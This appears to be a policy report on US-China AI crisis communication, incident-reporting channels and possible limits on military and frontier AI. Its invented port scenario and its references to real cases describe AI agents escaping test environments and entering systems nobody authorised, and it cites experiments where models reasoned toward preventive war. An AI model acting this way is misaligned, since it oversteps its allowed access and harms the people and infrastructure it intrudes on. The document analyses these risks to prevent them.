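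American analysts already discuss intervening to stop China's AI development. CNAS (2026) recommends that US policymakers hold an exercise to test when and how the United States might do so, although it also calls for a diplomatic channel with Beijing on AI. Chinese officials could reasonably ask what kinds of intervention the Americans had in mind, even though an exercise is not a plan to attack.

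A RAND newsletter compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has a reason to act selfishly even though both would do better by cooperating. Each country may speed up because it fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge. RAND also describes a way out, in which both decide that the dangers of rushing outweigh the advantage of being first. That would ease much of the fear, but each government would still have to believe that the other had reached the same conclusion.

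Payne tested a version of this fear with scenarios about a rising power and a declining one. In every such game, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. The design encouraged this reasoning. In one game, Claude referred to an instruction that the opportunity might not come again. The result shows that models can follow the logic of preventive war when someone sets it out for them, but not that they, or real leaders, would reach it unprompted.

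This fear would also make the other kinds of incident more dangerous. If an American agent entered a Chinese AI company's computers by mistake, officials who already expected sabotage would readily believe that this was it.

### How an accident could look like an attack

The following scenario is invented, though its delays resemble those in real cases. On a summer night, an American company is testing an unreleased AI agent. The US Navy is holding exercises near Taiwan that week. All times are in Beijing time, 12 hours ahead of Washington.

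- 2 p.m.: The agent, which is supposed to collect shipping data, gets into the computers of a Chinese port. The software that schedules the cranes crashes. It is 2 a.m. in Washington, and nobody at the company notices.
- 3 p.m.: Engineers at the port find the intruder and trace it to rented servers in the United States. The port also supplies Chinese warships.
- 5 p.m.: Security officials in Beijing hear about the intrusion. They know about the American exercises, and disabling a supply port would be a sensible first step in a blockade. They report a possible attack.
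- 7 p.m.: China disconnects its other ports from outside networks and puts nearby naval units on alert.
- 8 p.m.: American intelligence detects the alert but can find no reason for it. The Pentagon sends up more patrol aircraft and asks for a call with a senior Chinese officer, who does not respond.
- 10 p.m.: The extra aircraft appear on Chinese radar. Officials who had doubted that this was an attack begin to change their minds.
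- Midnight: The company's staff arrive at work in California and discover that the agent left its test environment. They do not know where it went, and they call their lawyers first.
- 6 a.m.: The company works out that the agent entered the port and tells the US government.
- 8 a.m.: Washington informs Beijing that the agent was American, that nobody ordered the intrusion and that the company has shut the agent down.

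The message is true, but it arrives 18 hours after the intrusion, and Beijing would expect a government that had been caught to say the same thing. The most likely result is still a tense few days, since neither side has fired on the other and both have time to reconsider. A collision between a patrol aircraft and a Chinese fighter that night would make de-escalation much harder.

In this timetable, the company finds the problem within ten hours, which is optimistic because OpenAI needed weeks in the Australian case. The Chinese officer's silence is a more pessimistic assumption, but it matches what happened in 2001 and 2022.

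No American could have sent an accurate warning before midnight, because none knew about the agent. China could have asked about the intruder at 3 p.m. and identified the servers, which might have led American officials to the company that evening. Lim and Kok report a similar argument from Sun, who thinks named contacts and emergency procedures would help the two sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. But Chinese officials might hesitate to ask, because asking would reveal that someone had disabled an important port. At 8 p.m. the Pentagon could also have told Beijing that it was sending up aircraft because of the Chinese alert, even before it knew what had caused the alert.

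## What would an AI incident channel need in order to work?

For an incident channel to work, the United States and China would have to agree in advance on what to report, who may report it and how quickly the other side should answer. They would also need AI companies to alert their own governments within hours. Officials could probably settle the procedures in a few meetings. Getting alerts that quickly depends largely on domestic law, and the deadlines in US state laws would let a company wait days or weeks after a crisis began before reporting it.

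### The main proposals

Godek and Elmgren published one of the fullest designs in September 2026 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They propose a standing dialogue with four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and each country's AI rules
- setting procedures for notifying each other of incidents
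- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

Only the notification procedures resemble a hotline. The definitions and routine exchanges would give officials shared terms and contacts they already know before an emergency. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The two governments would introduce the arrangement in phases. Godek and Elmgren borrowed the format from the MMCA, which suits regular meetings better than urgent notification.

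Soon after the Beijing summit in May, Elmgren and Koh had outlined a lighter version in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a voluntary channel for sharing technical facts about incidents. They argued that the existing lines are too slow, lack AI specialists and are too exposed to politics. They also expected Washington to worry that China would demand concessions for taking part. They thought the best protection against this was for both governments to feel roughly equally at risk. They saw signs of this in China's 2025 national emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

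*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024), written for Lawfare about three weeks after the Geneva talks, stays closer to Cold War practice. Its model is the 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to warn each other about nuclear weapons accidents and some planned missile launches. An AI version could include notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. That would be much harder to agree on than accident warnings, because companies and militaries usually keep such plans secret.

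Christopher LaRoche also used Cold War contacts as an example in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes, he argued that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants a notice and no common understanding of how to respond. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, emphasize routine. They think Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking".

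Among Chinese scholars, Xiao would start with emergency contact points between agencies. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Sun Chenghao has focused more on rules than on the link itself. AI Safety in China reported that in May he called for detailed frameworks for assessing and controlling nuclear risks from AI, and for joint assessment of cross-border dangers such as loss of control over AI agents.

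| Proposal | Form | Subject | Civilian or military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godek and Elmgren | Standing dialogue with notification procedures | AI risks and incidents | Both, with existing defense channels for physical systems such as drones |
| Elmgren and Koh | Voluntary notification channel | Malfunctions, misuse, theft and loss of control | Civilian |
| Ruhl | A new hotline, or an agreement to use existing ones | Accidents, with possible notice of training runs and military deployments | Both |
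| Xiao | Contact points that could grow into a crisis mechanism | Major incidents, cyber events and vulnerabilities | The relevant agencies |
| Jiang | Hotline | Unusual AI operations, especially in cyberspace | Military |

### What counts as an incident

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as "a discrete event" in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. They would also exclude clearly hostile acts by either state from the channel.

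Their definition suits disasters but could miss the accidents most likely to cause a misunderstanding. OpenAI's agent endangered nobody when it entered the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. A similar intrusion into a Chinese ministry might not have qualified as an incident either, although Chinese officials could easily have mistaken it for espionage. A better test for this channel might be whether the other government would suspect an attack if it discovered the event without an explanation.

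An undated memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, proposes numerical thresholds for reporting. Governments would report an incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost over $200,000, or caused a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour. Officials could apply these thresholds quickly, but they are low. One factory accident could meet them without affecting the other country, and frequent reports like this would make an important one easier to miss.

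Xiao would have the channel cover unexpected behavior by frontier models and notices about AI vulnerabilities. Developers often see unexpected behavior in testing, so the governments would have to say how serious it must be to report. A notice that helps the other country fix a vulnerability may also help that country's hackers exploit it.

The dangers are hard to rank by risk. In a paper on AI-powered military crises, Brookings, a Washington think tank, considered multiplying each crisis's probability by its seriousness but found no widely accepted way to estimate the probability. An alternative is to count the foreseeable scenarios that could lead to each kind of crisis.

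Incidents can also start outside the United States and China. Ruhl imagines China learning that a third country's AI is accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to enter systems linked to critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing might then have only minutes to coordinate. In November, Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to warn about its own models, which would not cover this case.

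The two countries also use some of the same words differently. Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds of Track 2 talks since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Brookings explains that their experts decided to write parallel American and Chinese glossaries so that each side would know what the other meant. In Munich in February 2024, they compared official definitions of six terms, including "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems", without trying to merge them, Brookings reported that year. At another round a year later, they proposed 20 terms for AI risks, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

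At that pace, a full shared vocabulary could take many years, but the channel does not need one. The two governments can avoid most disputed terms by reporting facts on a notification form. "An American company's AI agent entered this server at 2 p.m." is clear without an agreed definition of "loss of control".

### Who sends a warning, and who answers

Chinese officials have usually waited for their leaders to decide on a response before talking to Washington in a crisis. The channel should therefore require as little as possible of the person who receives a warning. A duty officer could have standing permission to confirm that a message has arrived, pass it to specialists and ask factual questions, but not to state China's position.

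China's leaders would have to approve this arrangement in advance. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), thinks official talks matter partly because they bring a "green light from the top in China". American officials would need standing permission too, or a warning could take hours to pass between a company's lawyers, CAISI and the White House. Choosing the agencies will be difficult because, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single American institution is clearly responsible for diplomacy on AI risks, and China has a similar problem.

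The recipient also has to know that a message is genuine. An AI agent that can break into servers may also be able to forge an email or imitate an official's voice. The United States and the Soviet Union ran their 1963 hotline over a dedicated line and encrypted it with key tapes that each country delivered through its embassy in the other's capital. Washington and Beijing could exchange digital keys in person, test the line daily and keep a second route for confirming urgent messages.

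The line should not depend on networks that an AI incident might disable. The institute where Kelly and colleagues work has a project, CATALINK, to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict. Even a perfectly secure line can confirm who sent a message but not whether the message is true.

### What a message should contain

According to AsiaOne, Jiang thinks either government could use a hotline to tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The last message may be the most useful, because officials can send it before they know much.

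The undated memo calls for a fuller summary that includes a model card (a developer's description of a model and its limits), the nature of the failure, whether anyone has contained it, its effects and the planned follow-up. Officials would rarely know all of this in the first hours, and an American company would probably resist giving the Chinese government a description of an unreleased model. A short first message followed by updates would be more practical.

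In the invented port case from the previous section, Washington could say in its first message when the company's agent escaped, which servers it was using, whether it was still running, and when to expect an update. Chinese engineers could then compare the server addresses with their own logs.

Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees another benefit in standard short messages like those of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. To use them, governments would have to start working through technical and organizational questions, and that work might eventually lead to broader AI rules. Elmgren and Koh suggest drawing on existing templates, including the OECD's framework for reporting AI incidents.

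Each government would want to withhold some details, such as a model's weights, an unfixed software flaw or anything its spies had learned. According to China Daily, Chan recommends "selective sharing", which would start with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. The governments would gradually share more, instead of negotiating detailed disclosure requirements at the start.

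Elmgren and Koh would also keep attribution, meaning judgments about who was responsible, out of the channel. This would discourage officials from using the channel to trade accusations, but it cannot be a strict rule, because after an intrusion the recipient will want to know above all whether the other government ordered it.

Some replies would have to come very quickly. Experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue warn that a government might have minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked, AsiaOne reports. A duty officer could acknowledge a message in that time, because an acknowledgment concedes nothing, but a full answer might take hours. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) points out that the planned channel has no enforcement or verification mechanism, so neither side could force the other to reply. But if they had agreed to acknowledge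 messages within 30 minutes, a sender who had heard nothing by then would know to try another route.

### How a warning could arrive too late

A government can warn others only about incidents it knows about. Al-Sayed notes that the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle information about what governments themselves have done. But a company is usually the first to know about an AI accident, and some of the hacking incidents of 2026 became known only because companies reported them.

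Two American states have set deadlines for such reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours. China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious incidents within one hour, and most other network operators have four hours.

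The table applies these deadlines to the port scenario, assuming that it starts on a Monday and that each law covers it. All times are Beijing time. The agent gains access at 2 p.m., and China puts nearby naval units on alert at 7 p.m.

| Deadline | When the clock starts | Latest time for the report | Who receives it | Timing relative to China's alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's one-hour rule | The port finds the intruder at 3 p.m. Monday | 4 p.m. Monday | Chinese authorities | 3 hours before |
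| The memo's proposed 48 hours | The agent gets in at 2 p.m. Monday | 2 p.m. Wednesday | The Chinese government | 43 hours after |
| New York's 72 hours | The company discovers the escape at midnight on Monday night | Midnight on Thursday night | New York State | 77 hours after |
| California's 15 days | The company discovers the escape at midnight on Monday night | Midnight on a Tuesday night, 15 days later | California's emergency office | More than 15 days after |

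Chinese authorities would know about the intrusion by Monday afternoon, but American officials might not know until Thursday night or much later if a company took all the time the law allows. Even then, the report would go to California's office, which may pass it to the federal government but does not have to.

SB 53 might not cover the port incident. The law counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and the agent hurt nobody. Its 24-hour reporting deadline applies only to an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies can report sooner than the law requires, and the one in the scenario did so six hours after discovering the escape.

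Shorter reporting deadlines would not fix slow detection. In the Medicare case, counting from August 12, when OpenAI had the intrusion on record, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by August 15 and a 15-day rule by August 27. A report under either rule would have reached Australia sooner than OpenAI's actual warning, but a government that had found the intruder in June would already have drawn its own conclusions.

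China's rules also have a gap. They mainly cover networks that have suffered an incident, so a Chinese developer whose agent broke into an American company might not have to tell Beijing within hours.

Al-Sayed considers a channel modeled on the risk reduction centers pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable. Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped but would start building the channel anyway, because AI risks are growing quickly and better reporting could take too long. Their case is stronger because a government can also use the channel to ask questions, as Beijing could have done when the port found the intruder. It would have been 3 a.m. in Washington, so someone there would need to be on duty overnight.

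### False alarms and lies

Some warnings will be wrong. A company may report an escaped agent and later find that it never left the test environment. If false alarms lead to penalties or public embarrassment, officials will wait until they are certain before warning the other side. The undated memo therefore recommends voluntary, confidential reports that carry no punishment. Elmgren and Koh would keep the channel active through regular non-emergency exchanges, which should also make officials less alarmed by a mistaken warning and less likely to treat it as a trick.

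A government could also lie by attacking and then blaming a rogue AI agent, or by sending a false warning to persuade its rival to disconnect important systems. The recipient should keep its defenses running and check every message against its own evidence. Server addresses and times would help, although a capable attacker could prepare false ones. If one country's reported accidents kept hitting useful military targets, its rival would soon stop believing its explanations.

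Honest mistakes, such as a sincere denial that later proves wrong, may be a more common problem. A standard first reply could prevent this. Officials would say that they knew of no government operation and were asking American companies to check their systems, rather than issue a flat denial.

### One channel or two

Ruhl would let one hotline handle both civilian and military AI. The sender would then not have to decide whether an incident was civilian or military before reporting it. That could be difficult in a case like the port, where a civilian company's agent disrupts a supplier of Chinese warships.

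Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because they think politics can disrupt military institutions more easily than civilian ones. China cut military contacts after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, but Kimmel notes that it also suspended climate talks and law enforcement dialogues. Civilian control might therefore offer less protection than Elmgren and Koh hope.

Jiang argues for a military hotline on grounds of speed. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other might interpret the response as an attack and retaliate. Military cyber specialists would be better placed than diplomats to recognize what was happening and stop it. But the hotline would probably depend on the same Chinese command system that has left earlier American calls unanswered.

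Godek and Elmgren would instead bring military and civilian cybersecurity representatives together in one dialogue, and leave military AI in the physical world to the MMCA, the Defense Telephone Link and regular defense policy talks. This seems the most practical division, because a commander can order a drone to turn around but is unlikely to know why a company's AI agent entered a port. Each government would still need a rule that military officials who receive a warning immediately share it with their civilian counterparts, and vice versa. Otherwise China's navy could stay on alert for hours after the Foreign Ministry had received an explanation.

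### Reviews and exercises

After an emergency, the two governments would need to work out what had happened and whether the channel had helped. Godek and Elmgren include this among their dialogue's functions. The undated memo would give the task to a group of developers from both countries, but American companies would be reluctant to explain their failures to Chinese competitors, especially amid disputes over distillation. A private meeting of officials and their technical advisers, like the annual US-Soviet naval reviews, would be easier to accept. The joint technical working group proposed by Xiao, which would meet regularly, could serve the same purpose.

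Both countries would have to report incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says exchanges on incident reporting must be reciprocal, according to AI Safety in China. The United States might do most of the reporting at first, because American models caused the best-known incidents in the summer of 2026. American officials may find that hard to defend at home, even though reporting would let them explain events that Beijing might otherwise blame on them.

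DefenseScoop (2024) described Track 2 talks in which American and Chinese experts worked through scenarios involving AI. In one role-play between two fictional countries, one side's weapon hit a plane and killed the other side's pilot, and the side responsible had to show that an algorithm had gone wrong and that it had not intended the attack. An official said the scenarios and case studies were meant to show that broad principles alone would not help the two militaries in real situations. This is one account of an unofficial exercise, but it supports agreeing on procedures as well as principles.

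AI Safety in China reports that Xiao has recommended joint or parallel scenario exercises on AI risks. In parallel exercises, the two governments could work through the same scenario separately and compare only the results, without revealing how they make decisions. They could also test the channel by sending a practice warning at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing how long it takes to reach someone who understands it.

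## What limits on AI could the two countries accept?

The United States and China are most likely to accept limits on things that neither wants to do, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. They made a pledge of that kind in 2024. Agreement is harder on limits to weapons that both militaries want, and hardest on limits that would slow the development of frontier models, because the United States leads in that area and intends to stay ahead.

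The table orders six possible limits from least to most demanding.

| Limit | What it would forbid | What the United States would give up | What China would give up | Closest thing either has accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | AI deciding to use nuclear weapons | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, unless it wants automatic retaliation | The joint pledge of November 2024 |
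| Human involvement in military decisions | AI starting major operations on its own | Very little, unless the rule also covers automatic defenses | The same | The understanding Bessent described in November 2026 |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Anything from weapons nobody can stop to all weapons that choose their own targets | Under a broad ban, drones that can fight without a radio link | The same | US internal rules; Chinese support for banning a narrow class |
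| Sparing nuclear command systems | AI-assisted hacking of the systems that control nuclear forces | Ways to disrupt Chinese missiles in a war | Ways to disrupt American satellites and communications | A 2015 UN norm on critical infrastructure |
| Testing before release | Releasing a frontier model before it passes agreed checks | Time, and some secrecy about its models | Some freedom to publish model weights | Separate checks at home |
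| Slowing or capping development | Going faster or further than an agreed limit | Under a cap, its lead | Under a common slowdown, its chance to catch up soon | Nothing |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made their pledge in Lima on November 16, 2024. Both governments' English accounts use the same central phrase, the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House wrote that the leaders "affirmed" this need, while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the word "stressed" in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

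In the American readout, the leaders also stress the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's Foreign Ministry left this out of its English text, so only the nuclear pledge appears in both.

That pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither readout mentions early warning, the choice of targets or the equipment that carries launch orders. A military could hand all three to AI without breaching the pledge, as long as a person gave the order.

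The pledge changed almost nothing for the United States, whose own nuclear policy had required a human "in the loop" since 2022. China's leaders also keep tight personal control of their nuclear weapons. The best military argument for automation is that it could guarantee retaliation if an enemy killed the leadership first, and the Soviet Union built a partly automated system, called Perimeter, for that purpose. China has some reason to consider such a system because its arsenal is much smaller than that of the United States and it worries about a disarming first strike. But the Communist Party would have to give a machine authority over nuclear weapons that it does not give its own generals.

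The two governments could extend the pledge to early warning, for example by promising that officers would check any AI-generated alert against a separate source before it reached the president. Such a promise would concern how their warning systems work, which militaries prefer to keep secret.

### The Shenzhen understanding

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Bessent described a much broader understanding in a television interview. AsiaOne quotes two versions of it. In one, people "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, the two sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

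The version about major operations would require neither country to give up anything, since no government is known to want software that can start a war by itself. The version about "any" military decision could cover weapons that both navies already use. The Phalanx gun on American warships has an automatic mode that can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile, because a sailor would react too slowly. Chinese warships have similar guns. A sailor turns the automatic mode on and can turn it off, which might count as human involvement, but that standard would permit almost any weapon that a person can switch off.

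The Chinese account does not show which version Xi accepted, if either. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article does not mention military decisions. Xi had made a similar appeal in Washington two months earlier, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported, so it may have been a standard line. Xi may have agreed to more in private, or Bessent, who called the understanding one of the trip's major achievements, may have presented a general remark as a specific commitment.

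Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding covers far more than the Lima pledge, but it is weaker for now because the two governments have not put it in writing. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect it. That is believable for a promise about major operations, but the two militaries compete over the weapons that a broader promise would restrict.

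### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Its rules for these weapons are in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some systems from these reviews, including operator-supervised defenses against sudden or massed attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for others when the military need is urgent.

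The 2023 directive therefore sets up a procedure but does not ban any type of weapon. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time because it is an internal rule.

China has gone further in principle. In 2018 it told the UN weapons talks in Geneva that it favored banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, although not their development. In a paper for the same talks in 2022, it separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. It gave the unacceptable kind five features:

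- It is lethal.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the setting or the target.
- It can learn from its surroundings and develop in ways that people did not expect.

A ban based on China's definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons would cover almost nothing that either military is likely to buy, because few commanders would want a weapon that attacks indiscriminately and cannot be stopped. Suppose a drone circles over an area for hours, picks out radars and attacks them without asking its operator, who can still order it home. The Pentagon would classify the drone as autonomous and would normally send it for review. China could call it acceptable because somebody can stop it and it attacks only radars, so the ban would not cover it.

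Both countries have the same strong military reason to oppose a stricter ban. In a war over Taiwan, each side would try to jam the other's communications, and a drone that needs a person's approval for every strike can't attack once it loses contact. In 2023 the Pentagon started a program called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones, partly to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. China is the world's largest maker of small drones and has its own plans for drone swarms.

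The two countries have taken part in several attempts to write international rules, none of them binding.

| Occasion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action at the military AI summit in The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Wrote and endorsed it | Did not endorse |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | In favor | Abstained |
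| Blueprint from the military AI summit in Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| General Assembly committee vote on autonomous weapons, November 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| Declaration at the military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

More than 50 countries have endorsed the Political Declaration, the main American effort. They promise to test military AI thoroughly, to have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version, in February 2023, also included human control over nuclear weapons. Washington removed that commitment before other countries signed on in November, then reached a similar one with China a year later. China probably refused to endorse the declaration at least as much because the United States wrote it as because of its content,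 most of which a careful military would want to do anyway.

The American position changed more than the Chinese one. In December 2023, the United States was one of 152 countries that voted for a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons. In November 2025, it was one of five that voted against a similar text in committee, while 156 voted in favor. China has been more consistent, supporting broad principles but holding back when others proposed detailed rules or a timetable for a treaty.

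A binding treaty on autonomous weapons came up again in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty on weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' count, 130 countries favor a legally binding instrument and only about a dozen oppose one, including the United States, Israel and Russia. By the middle of the conference, the group had counted 98 supporters (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

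The convention works by consensus, so the number of states on each side mattered little. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report on the last. The delegates agreed on a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not decide what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Jurist also blamed the outcome on American and Russian opposition in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Because those two countries objected, China did not need to block anything, so the result is a poor guide to what it would have signed.

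A US-China limit might start from a proposal made around the conference by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. He called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behavior humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. China's list already covers most of the uncontrollable weapons he would ban, and American commanders have no use for them either. A ban on targeting people would affect military plans, and neither government is close to accepting it.

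The US and Chinese militaries could state that their 2014 and 2015 rules of behavior for ships and aircraft also apply to uncrewed ones, and add a minimum distance that drones must keep from the other side's forces. These steps could help prevent the collisions and misread maneuvers that could start a crisis. A ban on uncontrollable weapons would do little to prevent them. Each military would lose some freedom to use drones for close surveillance, which China might welcome and the US Navy would resist. But both have already signed the rules being extended, and neither would have to reveal how its drones work.

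### Sparing nuclear command systems

AI agents that are good at hacking add urgency to an older proposal that rivals promise not to attack the computers and communications that control each other's nuclear forces. A government that found an intruder in those systems might fear it was about to lose its ability to retaliate. American and Chinese experts examined the problem in a 2021 joint report for the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. A major concern was that the victim of an intrusion may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack.

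With AI, a break-in could also be unintentional. An agent sent to collect intelligence from an ordinary military network could enter a nuclear one on its own, much as OpenAI's agents reached systems that nobody had told them to enter. A rule against "AI-assisted" attacks would be difficult to apply because the victim often could not tell whether the attacker had used AI. A simpler agreement would ban attacks on nuclear systems by any means and bar each military from letting an AI agent choose its own targets in the other's military networks.

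A full ban on such attacks would limit how both countries could fight a conventional war, because it would protect equipment that nuclear and conventional forces share. American early-warning satellites can detect the launch of conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, and the same command network may direct both. In a war, China would want to blind the satellites that help American forces shoot down its conventional missiles, and the United States would want to disrupt orders to DF-26 units targeting American bases on Guam.

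China would probably gain more from a promise covering only nuclear systems, since its smaller force is easier to disable. American planners would give up an option to limit damage in a nuclear war by stopping Chinese missiles before launch. In return, they would lower the chance that frightened Chinese leaders would fire early.

Both governments have accepted related limits on hacking. In 2015 a UN group that included American and Chinese experts agreed that states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure by hacking, and the General Assembly endorsed its report. That September, Obama and Xi promised that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets. American officials later accused China of breaking that promise. They have also accused Chinese hackers of hiding in American power and water systems to prepare for a war, which Beijing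 denies.

Given that record, a short declaration about systems that serve only nuclear forces seems possible. One that also covers satellites shared with conventional forces seems much less feasible. Even the short declaration would be hard to apply unless each side said roughly which systems it meant, and that would help the other side find them.

### Testing models before release

Limits on civilian models could affect companies and which country leads in AI, as well as military plans. Under the mildest limit, each government would block the release of a frontier model until testers had checked it for dangers the two countries had agreed on, such as the ability to carry out major cyberattacks or help someone make a biological weapon.

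Both countries already check models in their own ways. China requires companies to complete a security assessment and register with regulators before they offer many generative AI services to the public, although these checks focus heavily on what a chatbot may say. The United States has a "voluntary framework" for frontier models under an executive order of June 2, 2026. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls the framework a secret licensing system in all but name. The administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks that summer and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

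Some of the two countries' motives overlap. In August, Bessent repeated his aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The same day, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post that many people took as Beijing's conditions for talking. It suggested "joint testing and possible regulation" of "capabilities that could genuinely cause serious harm".

CCTV said the talks should separate a "genuine security threat" from what is "merely technological competition". It also said the United States should first prove that any rules also bind its own companies, by investigating firms such as Anthropic and subjecting them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States has mostly met the second demand, citing the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI and an Illinois law that will require outside audits. That assessment is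 generous, because the audits do not start until 2028 and China cannot judge whether a secret framework is strict.

The think tank is more persuasive when it argues that the American framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. American companies therefore face more restrictions in the United States than their Chinese competitors do. Beijing has little reason to make concessions in exchange for a system that does not restrict its companies.

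A common testing rule would still have drawbacks for China beyond the delay. Xi presents openness as an advantage of China's approach to AI, but testers would need to be far more cautious with open-weight models. A company cannot recall published weights the way it can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization in July, Xi also called for AI that is "secure and controllable", and some experts took this as a sign that Beijing might restrict open-weight models if they became a security problem.

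The choice of threshold would determine which country's companies were restricted first. In the Anglo-American tests described earlier, Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as top American models at building cyberattacks. A limit set between those scores would at first have restricted only American models. Chinese officials could accept it with no immediate effect on their own companies, but they would be committing those companies to the same checks when they caught up, perhaps within a year.

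American companies would also worry about secrecy, because a joint test might show Chinese officials what an unreleased American model can do and how to get around its safeguards. Each government would reveal less if it tested separately for the same dangers and reported only whether a model had passed. This would be a modest limit, and Bessent has already said the United States wants to discuss checks before release. The Trump administration has also floated the weaker idea of asking American and Chinese labs to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. Companies could start quickly, but this would not forbid anything.

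### Slowing or capping development

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,300 had signed by September. They warned that AI could soon improve too fast for people to understand or control, partly because models are increasingly able to help build their successors. They asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not specify how pacing would work. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

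The Center for American Progress tried to turn this into an agenda for the September talks with China. It proposed five results:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a definition of the "genuine security threat" that would require both countries to slow development
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that research on keeping AI under control should be public
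- a statement by Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control of AI

These measures would prepare for a later limit without slowing anything immediately. The definition of a threat would matter most because it would determine when the limit applied. The incident channel agreed that month is close to the red phone, but the two governments have said nothing publicly about pacing. They have not published a definition of a threat, a commitment to share research or a joint presidential statement about loss of control.

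Sharing safety research openly is attractive because one side could benefit even if the other did not reciprocate. The think tank reasons that American methods might make Chinese open-weight models safer, which would protect Americans too. Its claim that better control methods give no long-term competitive advantage is more doubtful, because businesses and militaries will prefer models they can rely on. A detailed description of how a company monitors its agents could also help someone evade the monitoring.

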